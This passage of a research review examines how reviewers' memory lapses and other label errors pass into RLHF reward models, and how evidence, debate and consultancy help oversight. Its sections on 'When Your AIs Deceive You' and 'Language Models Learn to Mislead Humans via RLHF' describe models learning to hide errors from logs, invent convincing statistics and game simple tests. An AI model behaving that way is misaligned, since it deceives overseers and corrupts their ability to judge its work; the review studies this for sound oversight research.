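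| Real disagreement | Tone, format and other matters of taste | Each person's view stays stable | Nothing, since nobody is wrong |

There is good evidence that vague guidelines contribute to disagreement. In *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements, researchers and reviewers disagreed over what counted as a harmless response to a harmful request, and redefining the task raised agreement by about 15%. Clearer guidelines were also among the changes that came before the rise in kappa in *HelpSteer2*.

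Expertise and effort matter too. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data to look for errors in computer code. The contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example but found fewer of the planted errors than AI critics did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, followed by gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the task. They don't mention memory, and the contractors had the code in front of them throughout. Nahum and colleagues also had three crowdworkers label each of 400 examples, and agreement between them was low, with a kappa of only 0.07. People whose memories failed in the same way should have agreed more than that, so inattention or lack of skill is a better explanation.

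Memory is an even weaker explanation for errors in PAWS, where reviewers only had to compare two sentences. One wrong label in BEGIN was on a reply that called Hillary Clinton "the nominee in 2016", which the source stated almost word for word. The articles in SummEval averaged 359 words, which a reviewer could reread in about two minutes.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to distinguish real disagreement from error. Four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained their choices. In a second round, they read everybody's explanations and marked which ones made sense. If annotators reject their own earlier explanation, it was probably a mistake, but if they stand by it after reading the others, the disagreement is more likely to be real. A shared false memory would pass this test unless somebody also reopened the source.

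Memory errors could still explain some of the results. Readers working from memory accept expected additions, such as the nationality that reviewers missed in the darts summary, and shared mistakes would produce perfect scores like those in SummEval. But the Moses illusion shows that readers also miss expected details when the text is in front of them, and several experts could have applied the same lenient standard. The causes may also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that these sources interact. For example, a hurried reviewer may rely on memory because looking things up takes too long.

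On this evidence, memory errors probably cause few of the label errors that researchers have found so far, because most of the sources were short. They could cause a larger share of the errors in labels that depend on long documents or conversations, which these studies mostly did not cover.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment could test this directly by varying whether reviewers can see the source, how long they wait before judging, and whether the errors are ones they would expect. It might work as follows:

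1. The researchers write a set of reports of several thousand words each, with three versions of each key detail. In the fire report, a cleaner, a guard or a visiting piano tuner raises the alarm. People who have not read the report rate how likely each version seems.
2. Working reviewers read one version of each report. The researchers tell them that they will check summaries later.
3. They judge the summaries either a few minutes later or the next day. Half still have the report available, and the software records when they open it and which passages they view. The other half can't see it again.
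4. Some summaries are faithful, some contain an expected error and some contain an unexpected one. Reviewers decide whether each is faithful, say how confident they are, and report whether they looked the detail up, remembered it or guessed.

If each report has several versions, the same sentence about a guard is true for some reviewers and false for others. If reviewers accept it equally often in both cases, they are judging by plausibility and remembering nothing useful. A group that never reads the reports would show how well people can do by plausibility alone.

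If memory is the problem, reviewers should miss many more expected errors when they can't see the source, and the gap between expected and unexpected errors should widen by the next day. Missing expected errors more often overall wouldn't be enough to show that memory is responsible, because careless reading could produce the same result even with the source open.

The other explanations predict different results. Inattentive reviewers should miss plenty of errors even with the report available, and the software might show that they never opened it. Reviewers who lack expertise should do worse on technical reports even after finding the right passage. To test whether the guidelines are too vague, the researchers could give half of the reviewers a precise definition of faithfulness, which should help mainly with borderline additions. Real disagreement should have little effect on how reviewers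 judge planted errors that plainly contradict the source.

The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of expected errors without the source and 25% with it. If every judgement were independent, about 150 judgements in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike. With 20 judgements per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use raises the requirement to about 435 judgements, or 22 reviewers, in each condition. Testing whether the gap between expected and unexpected errors widens would take roughly twice as many.

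Because the researchers would know the right answers, they could also measure *r* directly. If *r* were close to 0 for expected errors, and most reviewers judged each item correctly, a developer could remove many of those errors by adding a third reviewer. If *r* were close to 1, a third reviewer would remove almost none of them, and the money would be better spent on getting one reviewer to open the report.

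## How reviewers' errors pass into reward models

A reviewer who misremembers the guard and picks Summary B gives the developer one wrong label among many thousands, which hardly affects a reward model by itself. The mistake matters if other labels repeat it, but random mistakes cancel out.

### Random mistakes in the Bradley-Terry model

Developers usually fit reward models with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each output a score, *r*, and assumes that people choose output A over output B with this probability:

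P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a reviewer chooses either one is 50%. A lead of 1.39 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 80%, and a lead of 2.94 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the reviewers' choices as closely as possible, so the gap between two scores depends on how often reviewers chose one kind of output over the other.

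Suppose reviewers click the wrong button on a random fraction *f* of comparisons. A label can then favour an output because the reviewer preferred it and clicked correctly, or because they preferred the other one and misclicked:

observed preference = (1 − f) × true preference + f × (1 − true preference) = f + (1 − 2f) × true preference

If errors reverse 10% of labels at random (*f* = 0.1), a true preference of 80% appears in the labels as 74%, and the gap in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. The better output still scores higher, as it does for any *f* below 0.5. At 0.5, every preference appears as 50% and the labels contain no information about which output is better.

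Developers can make up for random mistakes by buying more labels. If a fraction f of the labels is wrong, close comparisons need about 1 / (1 − 2f)² times as many, which is 1.6 times as many when 10% are wrong and six times as many when 30% are. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this kind of noise on 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The trend its theory predicted still appeared, though a little less cleanly, and the paper suggests that training needs more samples to average out the noise. The errors came from the Bradley-Terry formula, so close comparisons had more of them, but no comparison was more likely to get a wrong label than a right one.

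### Mistakes that favour the wrong answer

Now take comparisons between a faithful answer and a more fluent one that contains an error. Reviewers who notice the error choose the faithful answer 95% of the time. Those who don't notice choose it only 40% of the time, because the other answer reads better. If reviewers notice the error with probability *q*, then

share choosing the faithful answer = 0.95q + 0.40(1 − q) = 0.40 + 0.55q

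| How often reviewers notice the error | Share choosing the faithful answer | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 67.5% | Faithful |
| About 18% of the time | 50% | Neither |
| One time in ten | 45.5% | Wrong |

Below the break-even rate of about 18%, buying more labels only makes the wrong result more certain.

These percentages are invented, and the break-even rate is sensitive to them. If reviewers who miss the error choose the faithful answer 48% of the time, only 4% of reviewers need to notice it. If instead those who notice the error treat it as a minor flaw and choose the faithful answer only 60% of the time, half of all reviewers must notice it. Some evidence suggests that people do treat such errors lightly. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) measured how strongly ten types of error affected people's overall scores for an answer. Refusing to answer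 had the most effect, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much less.

The two fire summaries are equally clear, so fluency gives no reason to prefer either. Reviewers who overlook the difference between them are in effect choosing at random, so the few who remember the cleaner would shift the overall preference towards Summary A. Reviewers who falsely remember a guard cause a bigger problem because they will choose Summary B on purpose. If enough reviewers expect a guard and so remember one, their error has the same effect as the fluent writing in the example.

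An average error rate can hide all this. If every reviewer noticed the error, the faithful answer would win 95% of the time, so a share of 45.5% is equivalent to reversing 55% of those labels. Suppose that such comparisons make up 4% of a dataset and that reviewers mislabel 10% of the rest at random. The overall error rate is then about 12%, which looks tolerable even though most of the labels on one kind of comparison are effectively reversed.

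A reward model could still get these cases right, because it applies what it learns from some comparisons to others. Reviewers will catch a summary that mentions a parrot when the source has none, and the reward model may learn from many such labels that contradicting the source is bad in general. Or it may learn only that strange claims are bad. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* gives some reason for pessimism, since it reports that reward models often put more weight on length and on agreeing with the user than on factual correctness, and names unreliable human feedback as a major cause.

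### Wu's corrupted labels

Wu, whose experiment with swapped choices showed how rarely people object to a false record, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, and used the result to train reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion).

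Wu measured the average gap between the scores for the chosen and rejected answers in 8,552 test comparisons that kept their original labels. Reversing 16.3% of the training labels halved this gap for DeBERTa, and reversing 32.6% halved it for Gemma. For close comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that reversing 25% would halve the gap.

Developers more often look at *pairwise accuracy*, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. For DeBERTa, this barely moved until the corruption was severe:

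| Training labels reversed | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Test comparisons where the model changed its preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy is steady partly because it ignores the size of the gap between two responses' scores, and random reversals shrink gaps without changing the typical order. But the last column shows that many individual preferences changed. With 10% of labels reversed, about 6% of the comparisons must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, so total accuracy barely moved. The corrupted models also relied more on length, whose correlation with the score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

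When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the widest gaps, the signal stayed largely intact, but reversing the 30% with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa's preference then changed on 40% of the test comparisons, almost as many as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random. Two summaries that differ by one plausible word are probably a close comparison for most reviewers, so the narrow-gap result bears most directly on memory errors. It is also an extreme test, since Wu reversed every label in the targeted group.

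Wu then checked whether a corrupted reward model picks worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from increasingly large samples of them. Wu used the reward model trained on the original labels to score the selected answers. When that model also made the selection, the best of 64 scored 0.335 higher than a random answer. When the selection was made by a model trained with half of the labels reversed, the improvement was effectively zero. Yet the scores that every corrupted model gave its own selections rose as the sample grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress.

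Software made all of these reversals, so none came from a reviewer's memory. They were added to the mistakes already in the dataset, which Wu puts at 10% to 15% of labels. The judge was trained on those labels too, so the test can't show whether the judge was right. Commercial reward models are much larger and may tolerate more label corruption, as Gemma did compared with DeBERTa, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The experiments do show that pairwise accuracy is a poor way to detect bad labels.

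### When evaluators see only part of what happened

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people compare the outputs as they really are. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when people see only part of what a model did:

1. A model does something, such as installing software.
2. The evaluator sees only some of it, such as a log file.
3. From the log, the evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and how good that would be on average.
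4. They compare two attempts using those averages, and choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. The developer fits a reward model as if the evaluator had seen everything.

With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns how good each attempt *looks* to the evaluator, and training then maximises that. In one of the paper's examples, the model being trained can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. An evaluator who is not suspicious enough of a log without errors will prefer attempts in which failures are hidden, so the model learns to hide them.

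A reviewer who has forgotten part of a source may prefer the wrong summary. Suppose Summary A correctly says that a cleaner raised the alarm, Summary B says that a guard did, and the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance it was the guard and a 30% chance it was the cleaner. If a correct sentence scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the reviewer would expect A to score 0.3 and B to score 0.7, when their true scores are 1 and 0. Training on labels from such reviewers would favour Summary B, and the labels would contain no evidence of the error.

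Lang and colleagues prove that if no behaviour both is the best and looks the best to people, the trained model must show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, people overestimate the model's work more than they would overestimate the best behaviour, and the work looks better to them as a result. In *overjustification*, the model reduces people's underestimates at the expense of the work itself. A model writing a summary might inflate it with plausible details that reviewers won't check, or overjustify by filling the page with quotations and leaving out much of the story. Neither definition requires intent. The proof covers direct preference optimization as well as RLHF with a separate reward model.

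A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believed could correct for some of these errors. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that allowed for the evaluator's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction can fail because some information is missing from the labels. If reviewers remember nothing about who raised the alarm, a developer can't tell from their choices how much they would have cared.

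The proof assumes a single evaluator who always sees the same part of the same event, but reviewers differ in what they remember. Some will remember the cleaner, so the reviewers' combined labels contain information about the right answer, though those who remember may be too few to outvote the rest.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that people's beliefs about a model's abilities affect which of its actions they prefer, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. Reviewers who think a model rarely invents details may therefore be more willing to trust a detail in its output over their own hazy memory.

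### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In the main task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is usually a little shorter than a word), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct, and could run it.

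The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either a reward model that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments or one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked the programs.

| What the model trained on | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
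|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy hardly improved. After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. People used the full three minutes before and after training, so they had not become lazier. But at an ordinary reading speed, they could read only about a fifth of such a passage in that time, so they had to skim, search or trust the argument.

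A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the experiment's code and found that the reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to be persuasive.

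Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three set-ups, the one with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and giving the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the newer model without the full story, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't learn the right answers, but something else in the set-up must have contributed to the drop in accuracy. The researchers did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the programming task. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they doubted that this accounted for most of the effect there.

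Wen and colleagues reply in the LessWrong version of the critique that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also point out that popular training software commonly cuts texts short.

On that reading, the experiment is an extreme case of the memory problem, because a reward model without the passage resembles a reviewer who has forgotten all of it and can judge only by plausibility. Training against that model produced errors that people accepted more often. Real reviewers remember a good deal of what they read, so the original figures probably overstate the effect of their forgetting.

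The reward model in the corrected run had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users, who often spend little time on each judgement, yet it still rewarded correct answers once the story was included in its input. This supports the idea that a reward model can learn to reward agreement with a source even from imperfect labels. It doesn't show what would happen if most of the labels on one kind of error were wrong.

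### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Researchers have designed many training methods that tolerate wrong labels. The labels alone don't show which are wrong, so every method relies on an assumption about the errors.

The simplest assumption is that all labels are equally likely to be wrong. If a developer knows the error rate, they can run the earlier formula backwards:

true preference = (observed preference − f) / (1 − 2f)

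With *f* at 0.1, an observed 74% becomes 80% again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for direct preference optimization called Robust DPO. *Loss* is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and Robust DPO replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − f) × loss for the label as recorded − f × loss for the label reversed] / (1 − 2f)

This removes the average effect of random flips. It fails when *f* reaches 0.5 because the denominator is then zero. According to the book, most real annotation has rates between 5% and 20%.

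The same correction makes a systematic error slightly worse. In the earlier example, reviewers who noticed the error one time in ten chose the faithful answer 45.5% of the time, and the error rate across the dataset was about 12%. The formula lowers the 45.5% to (0.455 − 0.12) / 0.76 = 44%, because it treats the majority's mistake as a real preference that noise has weakened.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of a labeling error separately for each comparison, using the lengths of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the gap between their scores. If the estimate exceeds 50%, training can treat the label as reversed. They tested the method on data in which they had reversed labels according to similar features. With 40% of labels reversed, a model with eight billion parameters reached 78.9% accuracy on clean test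 comparisons, compared with 65.0% for ordinary direct preference optimization and 64.0% for Robust DPO.

The researchers made their test harder by letting the method estimate the errors from length alone. But length is easy to measure, and the simulated errors depended on features the method was designed to use. Whether a reviewer misremembers a cleaner probably depends on how expected the detail is and whether they reopened the report, and the method measures neither. The proof that the method can estimate error rates reliably also assumes a model that already predicts the true preferences, and a model trained on the same reviewers' mistakes would not.

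Other researchers also regard content-dependent errors as the harder problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls learning from them an open challenge and warns that later training amplifies a reward model's errors. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a leading noise-tolerant method for simulated control tasks did significantly worse under some content-dependent errors. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that a new method did better with both random errors and errors that favoured shorter answers. Again, the researchers knew what made the errors likely because they had introduced them.

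Some methods use the model's own predictions to find suspicious labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) keeps full weight on every label that matches the model's prediction and reduces the weight of some that don't. The model's results did not get worse as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%. The proof that the method finds the reversed labels requires the first fit to point in the right direction. If the first fit already favours the guard, the method will reduce the weight of labels from reviewers who looked up the cleaner.

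Filtering has a similar weakness. *PORT* (2026) describes using an existing reward model to discard comparisons in which the two responses score close together. This method inherits the model's errors, and it can discard a whole comparison when only a few words are at fault. Two long summaries that differ only in who raised the alarm might be among the first discarded.

When several people label each comparison, developers can try to estimate which reviewers are reliable. *RE-PO* (2025) alternates between estimating which labels are correct, given each reviewer's apparent reliability, and updating the model and the reliability estimates. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method and explicitly assumes that every comparison has a true preference that nobody observes. These methods can work well against careless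 reviewers, whose mistakes are scattered. But like filtering by agreement, they can penalise the one reviewer who checked the report when the others share a false memory.

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision with small models and with people short of time. They conclude that repeatedly refining the labels matters more than preference optimization, and question whether developers should rely on preference training at all under such supervision.

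The method that comes closest to handling a shared, one-sided error uses outside information. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reduces particular biases in reward models with few labels, but somebody has to name the bias first. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI judge to estimate how likely it is that each choice resulted from a cognitive bias, such as relying too heavily on the first number one hears. They give less weight to labels that are more likely to reflect a bias.

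They tested this on questions designed to bring out such biases, with labels that favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Ordinary training on these labels left the model answering correctly 1.8% of the time. Training with the judge's weights left it answering correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. The method can therefore work even when most of the labels are wrong, a case in which averaging and the estimates of reliability fail.

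The method's success depended on how often the judge recognised each bias. The improvement over ordinary training was more than 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The method also needed about 20 examples of each bias with known answers to correct the judge's tendencies.

An anchoring mistake is often visible in the answer itself, but the sentence about the guard looks reasonable until someone compares it with the report. A judge for memory errors would therefore have to read the source. If it could do that reliably, it could point out the guard to the reviewer before they chose, leaving the developer fewer wrong labels to correct.

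## Oversight methods that put evidence in front of the reviewer

Wrong labels are hard to correct once reviewers have given them, so it would be better to prevent them. One way is to show reviewers the relevant passage while they judge. If the sentence "A cleaner noticed the smoke and raised the alarm" appears next to Summary B, the reviewer doesn't have to remember who raised the alarm or where in the forty pages to look.

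But somebody has to choose that sentence, and the reviewer depends on that choice. If the reviewer sees only the line about the guard opening the gates for the fire engines, they could easily approve Summary B. Researchers have tried several ways of supplying evidence, mostly with help from AI. These methods differ in what the reviewer still has to remember and in how they can mislead.

### Quotations with and without a verdict

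In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of AI assistance make people better at checking facts. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained people labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

They also built an AI rater, which worked in five steps:

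1. It split the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It copied out the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. It explained whether the quotations supported each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the rater 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the rater's confidence.

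In the first experiment, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without AI help, though they could search the web. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

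The next experiments tested nine forms of help, each with a separate group of about 72 people. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences for three of these groups and for a group without help. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
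| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI cases for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to adopt them, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Quotations with search results were the only help that reliably improved accuracy overall. They did no harm when the AI's verdict was wrong, perhaps because the AI had found useful evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. For example, an AI might quote the sentences about the cleaner and the guard at the gates, then wrongly conclude that the guard raised the alarm. A reviewer who sees only the quotations can still reach the right answer.

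In a larger run with quotations, the raters' majority votes were right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, higher than the AI alone and the 89.3% achieved with unaided raters.

Practice may account for some of that two-point gain, because the larger run was open to people who had taken part before, while the unaided raters came from the first experiment. By a later round, people's unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer made a reliable difference. The combined system scored 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. Showing these practised raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. They may have learned to find the useful evidence themselves, so that the AI could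 add little besides its conclusions.

These raters checked facts against the web and had not read a source beforehand, so they had nothing to misremember. The quotations mainly saved them from having to search. A reviewer who feels sure that the fire report mentions a guard might gain more from a quotation, even after plenty of practice, because they would otherwise see no reason to check. Jain and colleagues did not test this.

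### Debates about a passage the judge cannot read

An AI that chooses all the quotations may leave out the one that matters. *Debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives a second AI a reason to supply the missing quotation. Two debaters argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If one debater quotes the line about the guard opening the gates, the other can reply with the sentence about the cleaner.

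In some debate experiments, the judge can't read the source, so they are in the same position as a reviewer who has forgotten everything in it. The debaters have the full text and can quote short extracts, which software marks as genuine only if they match the text exactly. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions.

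The main experiments used questions about long stories, mostly science fiction, that people tend to get wrong if they only skim. In the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Workers who also saw extracts chosen by people who knew the story did better, but adding a written argument for each answer didn't help further. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision, but the arguments still made no reliable difference.

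In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges and recruited skilled debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team. They also tried GPT-4 as a debater. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI debaters more convincing by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most persuasive.

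| Experiment | What judges could see of the story | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Full text for a limited time, plus extracts | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Debaters' quotations | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Debaters' quotations | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
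| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Debaters' quotations | 60%, with no quotations | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4 did poorly as a debater partly because it used few quotations and often repeated them. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers, which made it a fairly harmless adviser. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they found a benefit and the earlier studies did not. Judges in the earlier studies could skim the story, they could not question the debaters, and the debates ended after at most one rebuttal, so debaters had little need to defend what they said. Khan and colleagues found that letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy, which casts doubt on the second reason. Their debates also stopped after three rounds, so debate can work without an open-ended exchange. The judges' access to the story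 looks like the most important difference. People who could skim the story and read extracts supporting both answers were already right about three-quarters of the time, which left less room for the arguments to improve their accuracy.

Neither of the successful studies tested judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so it is also unclear how much of debate's advantage comes from the arguments and how much from having both sides choose quotations. The amount of quotation can't explain the advantage, since human advisers quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters combined. Omissions by dishonest advisers mattered more. In 52% of the wrong decisions after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the adviser.

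Debate greatly reduces how much a judge has to remember. On average, the human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story, in sessions of about 1,000 words. The judges' screen also listed the quotations in the order they appeared in the story, so judges didn't have to remember the sequence.

But judges now depend on the debaters' skill and on their own attention. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used important evidence well. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, as someone might by arguing that warehouses have guards at night. A debate could have more than one of these problems.

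The method depends on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge without access to the text could not tell. Reviewers who have read the fire report and can reopen it are more like the judges in the earlier studies. A quotation that points them to the right page may give them most of the benefit, with an argument about it adding little.

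### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike the judges in the story experiments, who started with no view about the answer, a reviewer who remembers a guard starts with a wrong one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. The 68 participants, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims before and after either a debate or a session with one adviser. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less effectively than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and cited reference sources.

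Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy with a single adviser barely changed it (61.4% to 60.0%). Final accuracy among people with mainstream beliefs was 15 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. The gap was under five points among sceptics and could have been due to chance.

Debate's clearest benefit was protecting answers that were already right. People with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. For the fire report, this suggests debate would most help a reviewer who remembers the cleaner but starts to doubt that memory after reading Summary B. It gives less reason to expect debate to correct a reviewer who firmly remembers a guard.

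*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, with no hidden source and no system for checking quotations. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

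The two methods are harder to compare than they appear from those figures. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and the final nine-point gap is between groups of fewer than 100 people.

The same study is also relevant to developers who use several reviewers. When the researchers combined independent votes, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. Having people discuss the question with one another after a debate did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63%.

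### Research that confirms the answer

People can also do their own research instead of relying on evidence somebody else picked. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this works well once people have seen the AI's answer.

Recchia and colleagues began by re-examining an influential 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with an AI model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. On questions of factual knowledge, conversations that led to right answers averaged 4.5 turns from the person, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers. People did best when they asked the model nothing further. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

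This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one examines the model's reasoning. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, which are neither easier nor harder for the model than the rest. If the person accepts the model's answer to everything else, the pair will be right on 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 76% of questions. If the model is right 95% of the time, the person adds only one percentage point. The strategy also assumes that people can tell which answers they know. A reviewer who is wrongly sure that the answer is the guard would overrule a model that correctly named the cleaner.

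The pattern didn't appear in Bowman's other task, which used questions about long stories. People could not have known those answers in advance, so any benefit there must have another explanation.

In the first new experiment, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who talked with it were right 69%. A second group also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers and scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

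For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants went through these steps:

1. They said how likely each of the two possible answers was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right most of the time but not always. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions for how to check it.
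3. They revised their estimates.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.
5. They gave a final estimate.

People with the suggestions chose the right answer 73% of the time, and people without them 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants could have done as well by accepting its answer every time.

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat, but it often failed to uncover the mistake. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding no contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one if the answer was wrong. Experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it got wrong and judged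 only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

A reviewer who searches the report for "guard" and stops at the one who opened the gates makes the same mistake. It might help to ask reviewers to find out who raised the alarm before they see either summary. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide for themselves first. Recchia and colleagues also collected a first estimate, and it didn't prevent the problem. But most of their participants knew little about surgery or Lojban, so they had little reason to stick to their first guess. A reviewer who had already found the sentence about the cleaner would have specific evidence to check the summary against.

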